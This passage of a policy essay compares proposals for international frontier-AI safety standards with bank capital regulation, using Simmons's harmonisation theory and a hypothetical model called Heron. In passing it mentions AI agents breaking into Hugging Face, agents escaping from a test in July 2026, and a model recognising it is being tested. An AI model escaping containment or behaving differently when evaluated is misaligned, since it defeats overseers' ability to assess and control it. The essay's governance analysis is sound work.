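| Reporting format | Publish evaluation findings in a standardised format and create a shared public repository | Non-sensitive findings only; the repository "could" include red-teaming protocols |
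| Independent evaluators | Developers support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers build in ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Incidents | Signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing information promptly | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
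| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Another signatory's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

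Britain, France and Japan signed the declaration after not signing the Call in September. But Germany, Singapore, Australia and the European Commission, which had signed the Call, did not sign in Paris. Neither did the United States or China. Of the Network's ten members, only the United States and South Korea signed neither the September Call nor the November declaration. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers were among the companies that did not sign the declaration. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the declaration and the White House Accord.

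The reporting format is the most promising commitment, since countries can share a format without agreeing on how much risk to accept. If it required testers to report the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the safeguards in place, a reader in Singapore could interpret a red-teaming result from London. A format that required only a summary and a score would add little to the system cards that companies already publish.

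The promise on outside evaluators is much weaker than the Call's. Heron's developer could keep it by inviting a single firm to test the model for two days, then declaring that anything more would be disproportionate. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so each government can keep its own thresholds. The word "recognized" is still useful, because it would let a government accept a foreign standard without writing one itself.

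### If a model failed the test

Suppose most countries have agreed on 70 per cent as the limit for the virus questions, Heron scores 74, and its American developer wants to release it anyway.

| Design | Who would learn of the result | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The American regulator | The United States could lose its certificate if it did not act |
| Standards written by safety institutes | Whichever institute ran the test | Each government would decide under its own law |
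| Canada's board | The board, if the developer gave it access | Not settled |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | A delay, if US law gave it that power |
| The institution in the Call | The institution, if states let it verify tests | A meeting of governments |
| The Paris Declaration | Outside evaluators and national authorities | Whatever national law allowed |

Certification is the only design here in which other countries could penalise the United States for failing to act. It is also the one the present US government would be least likely to join. The weaker designs could attract more members. However, critics can fairly object that these designs would leave the developer free to release Heron in America, and that an official-looking evaluation might reassure the public without making anyone safer.

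Defenders of a weak body can point to the Basel Committee, which had no legal power and spent thirteen years on lesser agreements before it set a capital ratio. A board that compared test results would at least show governments where they disagreed. But the Basel Committee moved slowly, and AI models have changed far more in the past three years than banks did in those thirteen.

Countries also have some power without a new body. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, and it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and where they affected the EU, as Uuk reports. A Technology Stability Board could supply evidence to such regulators, which would impose the penalties. Acting together would matter more for countries with small markets, because a developer might leave if only one of them blocked Heron. The arrangement would still not stop an American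 developer from using Heron internally, and an escape during testing could affect people anywhere.

The next attempts at a wider agreement will probably go through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The EU is also pursuing common rules in the G20, G7 and UN. It hopes that the Democrats' victories in November's congressional elections will make the United States more willing to negotiate, but the president, who rejected a global scheme in September, remains in office.

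## When common standards hold and when they split

Almost every country with international banks adopted the Basel capital ratio, but governments have not yet agreed on a limit for any dangerous capability of frontier AI models. A theory from finance explains much of the difference.

### Two questions about copying

*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) examines rules for capital markets. The United States and Britain did so much of the world's financial business that they could choose rules to suit themselves and then deal with other countries' reactions. Simmons asks whether other countries gain by copying the dominant regulator's new rule, and whether their failure to copy it harms the dominant country.

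| Do others gain by copying? | Does divergence harm the leader? | Simmons's example | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bank capital | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives advice and training |
| No | Yes | Money laundering | The rule spreads only under political pressure, through a body that monitors and punishes |
| Yes | No | Company accounts | Companies adopt the leader's rule one by one, and international bodies matter little |
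| No | No | Information sharing between securities regulators | Little harmonisation |

A weak foreign bank could bring down American banks that had lent to it, so the United States cared about other countries' capital rules. Those countries also had reason to copy the Basel rules, because otherwise their banks would look inferior. By 1994, 92 per cent of the 129 countries in one survey reported using risk weights like Basel's.

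Common standards against money laundering are harder to maintain because a country that keeps its banking secrecy attracts more money as others give theirs up. The United States and its allies set up the Financial Action Task Force to pressure such countries. Turkey, for example, changed its laws after the task force sanctioned it.

The attraction of American investors was enough to get European companies to produce accounts under American rules. Daimler-Benz had to do so to list its shares in New York, and other European companies followed. Its 1993 results showed a profit of DM615 million under German rules and a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones. American regulators lost little if foreign companies kept using their own rules at home, so they gave the international accounting committee little support.

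The last example fits least well, as Simmons admits. Securities regulators dislike handing over confidential information about their own firms, yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety agreements with individual foreign counterparts. Wider cooperation followed the 1995 collapse of Barings, a British bank. Barings had built up a dangerous position split between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, so no single regulator could see all of it. A year later, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed agreements to share such information.

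### Where the AI cases belong

In finance, the countries with the largest markets also had the most experienced regulators. In AI, American companies lead the market, but the EU has written the most extensive binding rules. *Even Giants* (2022), which compares securities regulation with data protection, considers regulatory capacity alongside market size. On that basis, the United States has less influence over AI rules than its companies' market lead suggests, since its testing centre has a small budget and cannot compel anyone to take part.

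Bank capital began in the first row of the table, though the pressure on Japan in 1987 looks more like the second. Other countries now gain less by copying the leader's rules, because a stricter formula for trading losses does little for the reputation of a well-capitalised bank. The leader has also begun to loosen its own rules. Simmons's theory covers deregulation by the leader as well as new restrictions, so she would expect the British and European delays.

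Common standards for joint testing resemble those for company accounts. A small institute saves money by using a larger one's methods, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that harmonised safeguards will give the industry stability and confidence. Americans are no worse off if Kenya's testers use a different method to extract answers from a model's text. Simmons found that the accounting committee mainly gave international legitimacy to rules close to the American ones. The Network did something similar when it based much of its guidance on a NIST draft.

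The ISO/IEC standards belong in the same row, since exporters gain from a standard that foreign customers recognise. But Simmons's theory starts with a dominant regulator that has already made its choice, whereas the main sponsor of the standard on testing chatbots is Singapore, a small country. Singapore had room to lead because no large country had a finished rule of this kind to defend.

The EU's standards also spread through companies. Exporters gain from following them whether or not their own governments adopt them, so a government such as Canada's gains little by adopting them. The EU suffers little if Canadian employers use less carefully tested hiring tools at home. Neither side therefore has much reason to negotiate a treaty.

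Public reporting formats for AI documentation are easy to copy, and New York amended its law to resemble California's. Confidential test results are more like the information that securities regulators were reluctant to share, so governments are more likely to make bilateral deals than to set up a common archive. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may prompt more sharing, as the collapse of Barings did among financial regulators. Within months of the break-ins, the United States and China were discussing incident notices, and the signatories in Paris had endorsed prompt sharing.

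Limits on dangerous AI capabilities resemble rules against money laundering. A country with loose limits could attract developers while other countries bore part of the risk. Simmons would expect agreement only if the leading country, in this case the United States, pressed for it, and President Trump has rejected international control of AI. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries borrows methods from the Financial Action Task Force but lacks its powerful sponsor.

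Two of Simmons's assumptions are doubtful for AI. She expects the leader to keep its chosen rule even if other countries undercut it, because its market is large enough to withstand the competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes governments that see AI as a race and give up regulation to stay ahead, so the leader may not keep its rule. Simmons also concedes that the harm from divergence is hard to measure in advance, and for AI, estimates range from trivial to catastrophic. Someone who doubts that models can help make a virus would move capability limits out of the money-laundering row, and the theory cannot settle that dispute.

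### Testing the comparison with banks

The business news site Verdict reports that Pablo Hernández de Cos, while chair of the Basel Committee, recommended financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. The comparison depends on six premises, most of which hold less well for AI than for banks.

Banks have a common measure, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. The closest legal equivalent for AI is training compute, which the EU, California and New York all use as a threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a measure more like risk-weighted assets, which multiplies a model's compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose Heron's compute is 2 × 10²⁶. An evaluator who scores it 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach gets 2 × 10²⁵, while one who scores it 0.8 and 0.5 gets 8 × 10²⁵, four times as much.

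Mehta would reduce such differences with fixed tables for assigning the factors, and points out that banks' risk weights are estimates too. But those weights apply to assets in audited accounts, where assets must equal liabilities plus equity, so an auditor can find an error when the two sides don't match. Mehta accepts that AI capability has no equivalent check. There is therefore not yet a common number for a model's risk, although there is one for what goes into the model.

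Even in banking, the number tracks risk only roughly. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 of the world's largest banks. Risk-weighted assets were 45 per cent of total assets at the median American bank, but 28 per cent at the median bank in a group from the euro area, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. Under the American restrictions on internal models, the figure for that group would have been 36 per cent, so differences in method explain about half the gap. Supervisors seem to compensate by demanding higher capital ratios where risk weights are lower.

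At present, the link between number and risk is weaker in AI than in banking. The best argument for AI is that a test of a dangerous skill measures something closer to the harm than compute does. However, the score depends on how hard the testers try, and the model may recognise the test. Mehta's index has another weakness, because a powerful model in a sealed environment would have a reach close to zero. He therefore adds a small minimum, and the agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 showed why it is necessary.

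Verification could be easier for AI in one respect, because an inspector can rerun a test on an identical copy of Heron, whereas nobody can repeat a loan to see whether it defaults again. But the inspector needs access to the model, enough skill to test it and a method that others accept. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that evidence from unstandardised tests is difficult to verify or reproduce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on evaluation and verification than on institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Only a few well-staffed governments could verify developers' claims.

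The firmest premise is that a few states hold most of the market. The 29 banks come from seven jurisdictions and hold about 70 per cent of the world's bank assets, and frontier AI is even more concentrated, in the United States and China. Fewer governments would have to agree on AI, but these two are rivals, whereas the main parties to the 1988 accord were allies. Rivalry does not rule out a common standard. China sits on the Basel Committee and has applied the full output floor since January 2024, while the United States proposes to have no floor. But both countries have military reasons to keep their most capable AI secret, and those reasons do not apply to bank capital.

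The threat of exclusion from New York and London helped to secure the 1988 accord, but such threats had limits even then. Simmons describes a law that let the president cut foreign banks off from the American payment system if they refused to record large cash deposits. It achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation and the growth of rival payment systems abroad. In AI, the EU can credibly threaten to exclude a single developer, since most developers want European customers. But it cannot shut out all American AI without seriously harming itself, so it cannot credibly threaten the governments whose agreement matters most.

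Banks also share one another's losses. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks made up about 58 per cent of the assets of banks in the main reporting countries. A sound bank therefore had reason to want its competitors well regulated. Governments had reason to want this too. Esho and colleagues report that fiscal support has raised public debt by more than 20 per cent of GDP in the median banking crisis.

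AI developers share some losses. A disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. But a developer can also win customers from a rival that fails, and a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the industry. Mehta adds that no market continually reprices a developer's risk as lenders reprice a bank's, and that no central bank could step in after a dangerous model had spread. This makes prevention more important in AI but gives developers less reason of their own to demand strict common rules. Of the six premises, the premise of shared losses fails most clearly.

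### Banks' models and developers' tests

A developer that tests its own model is in a similar position to a bank that estimates its own risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found an unusually clean way to measure how banks used that freedom. After 2007, large German banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, so two banks could estimate the same company's probability of default in the same year while only one estimate affected a capital requirement.

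The banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 per cent lower for loans where the estimates affected required capital. Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the borrowers were. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, required capital for these loans would have been 76 per cent higher. Supervisors had approved all the models in advance.

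Behn and colleagues found no sudden cut in the estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed, and the underestimates were worst for new loans. A developer's results could drift in the same way without anyone falsifying a score. Suppose Heron needs stronger safeguards if it scores 70 per cent on the virus questions. Its testers improve their prompts until it reaches 68, then decide they have done enough. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they let the company avoid the safeguards.

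Researchers could look for this by comparing developers' scores with outside testers' scores before and after a threshold takes legal effect. If the gap widened only afterwards, and only for models near the threshold, the incentive would be the most likely explanation.

Estimates of loan risk are easier to check against events than estimates of AI risk. Thousands of borrowers default, so researchers could see within a few years that the German estimates were too low. Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so a test that understated the risk could go uncorrected until an attack happened. An AI model, unlike a loan, can also behave differently when it is being assessed.

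Developers' incentives are more mixed than banks', though. A bank nearly always gains from a lower risk estimate, but a developer wants to advertise its model's programming skill, which overlaps with hacking skill. A model that scored high on programming but low on hacking would arouse suspicion. This offers less protection against understated risks in biology, where few customers compare models on laboratory skills.

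Basel responded by limiting how far a bank's own figure could fall below a standard one. Mehta suggests that developers publish both their own figure and a standard one, so that outsiders can compare them. If Heron scored 68 on its developer's test and 74 on a common one, a regulator would know to ask about the six-point gap. This comparison requires a common test of dangerous capabilities, which the Network has not yet produced.

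### The cases side by side

GovAI counted about four language model releases a month since 2018 across the four large developers it studied. The table compares the AI cases with that pace.

| Case | Object harmonised | Legal force | Verification | US and China | Speed against model releases | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Measurement and a minimum ratio | None until members pass national rules | Supervisors check banks; members review one another's rules | Both | No comparison; 13 years to the first ratio | More capital, but methods are diverging |
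| Joint testing | Test methods | None | Members compare results; nobody checks use of the guidance | US only | 20 months to the first guidance, or about 80 releases | Three exercises and one guide |
| ISO/IEC standards | Vocabulary, test methods and management processes | Voluntary unless laws or contracts require them | Auditors certify management systems; no comparable scheme for red teams | Both | 45 months on Part 3 without a final text, or about 175 releases | One of four testing parts published |
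| EU standards | Ways to meet the AI Act | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Mostly self-assessment, with inspection by authorities | Neither on the committee; exporters must meet the Act | 41 months from first request to first citation, or about 160 releases | One standard cited |
| Documentation | Contents of reports | Binding in the EU and some US states; voluntary in the G7 | AI Office can question developers; OECD does not check substance | US developers take part; no Chinese developer in the G7 scheme | Main EU and state reports due at release | Overlapping contents, few comparable test results |

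Documentation standards keep up best because the duty to report applies to each release, whatever tests are current, while committees that write the tests fall behind. Bank capital is the only case in the table with a common minimum, and supervisors can act against a bank that falls below it. Even there, Baudino and colleagues found that total requirements ranged from almost 12 to almost 17 per cent, because countries add their own requirements to the shared 8 per cent.

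### Are crosswalks and mutual recognition enough?

Many advocates of interoperability think countries can cooperate well without common limits. Wasi and colleagues offer data protection as a precedent. EU law set the duties, and companies organised much of their compliance around ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. On this view, law defines acceptable behaviour and technical standards define how to demonstrate it, so countries can share standards while keeping their own laws. Faveri and colleagues add that citing the same standards in several countries' laws can discourage companies from seeking out a lenient regulator.

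Crosswalks are also becoming easier to maintain. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) splits ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act into individual obligations and matches them in a machine-readable file. A company would follow the EU's binding rules where they apply and reuse the rest of its compliance work elsewhere. This avoids the long negotiations that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the drawbacks of international coordination. The EU settled for mutual recognition of national accounting rules after it gave up on a European accounting body.

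The accounting example also shows what a crosswalk can miss. A table could have correctly matched "profit" in German rules to "profit" in American rules, even though Daimler had a DM615 million profit under German rules and a DM1.8 billion loss under American rules. Finding that difference required recalculating the accounts. Likewise, a crosswalk can show that Germany and Singapore both require a test of dangerous capabilities without showing that they run it differently.

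Wasi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their precedent, ISO 27001. It governs how a company manages information, whereas AI standards must also address model behaviour, which can change with a new prompt. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also acknowledges that the three documents it connects only partly address general-purpose models and agents. Connecting the documents does not provide a test that all three lack.

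Mutual recognition goes further, but it gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory whose certificate counts. Shared test methods and checks on the laboratories would limit this, but they would not help if two countries set different pass marks and had agreed to accept each other's decisions.

How much that matters depends on who bears the harm, as with regulatory experiments. Crosswalks and mutual recognition are probably enough for products such as Heron Hire, whose harm stays mostly in the country that approved them. If a model can help someone make a virus, Germany has good reason to care about the limit Singapore sets as well as the test it uses.
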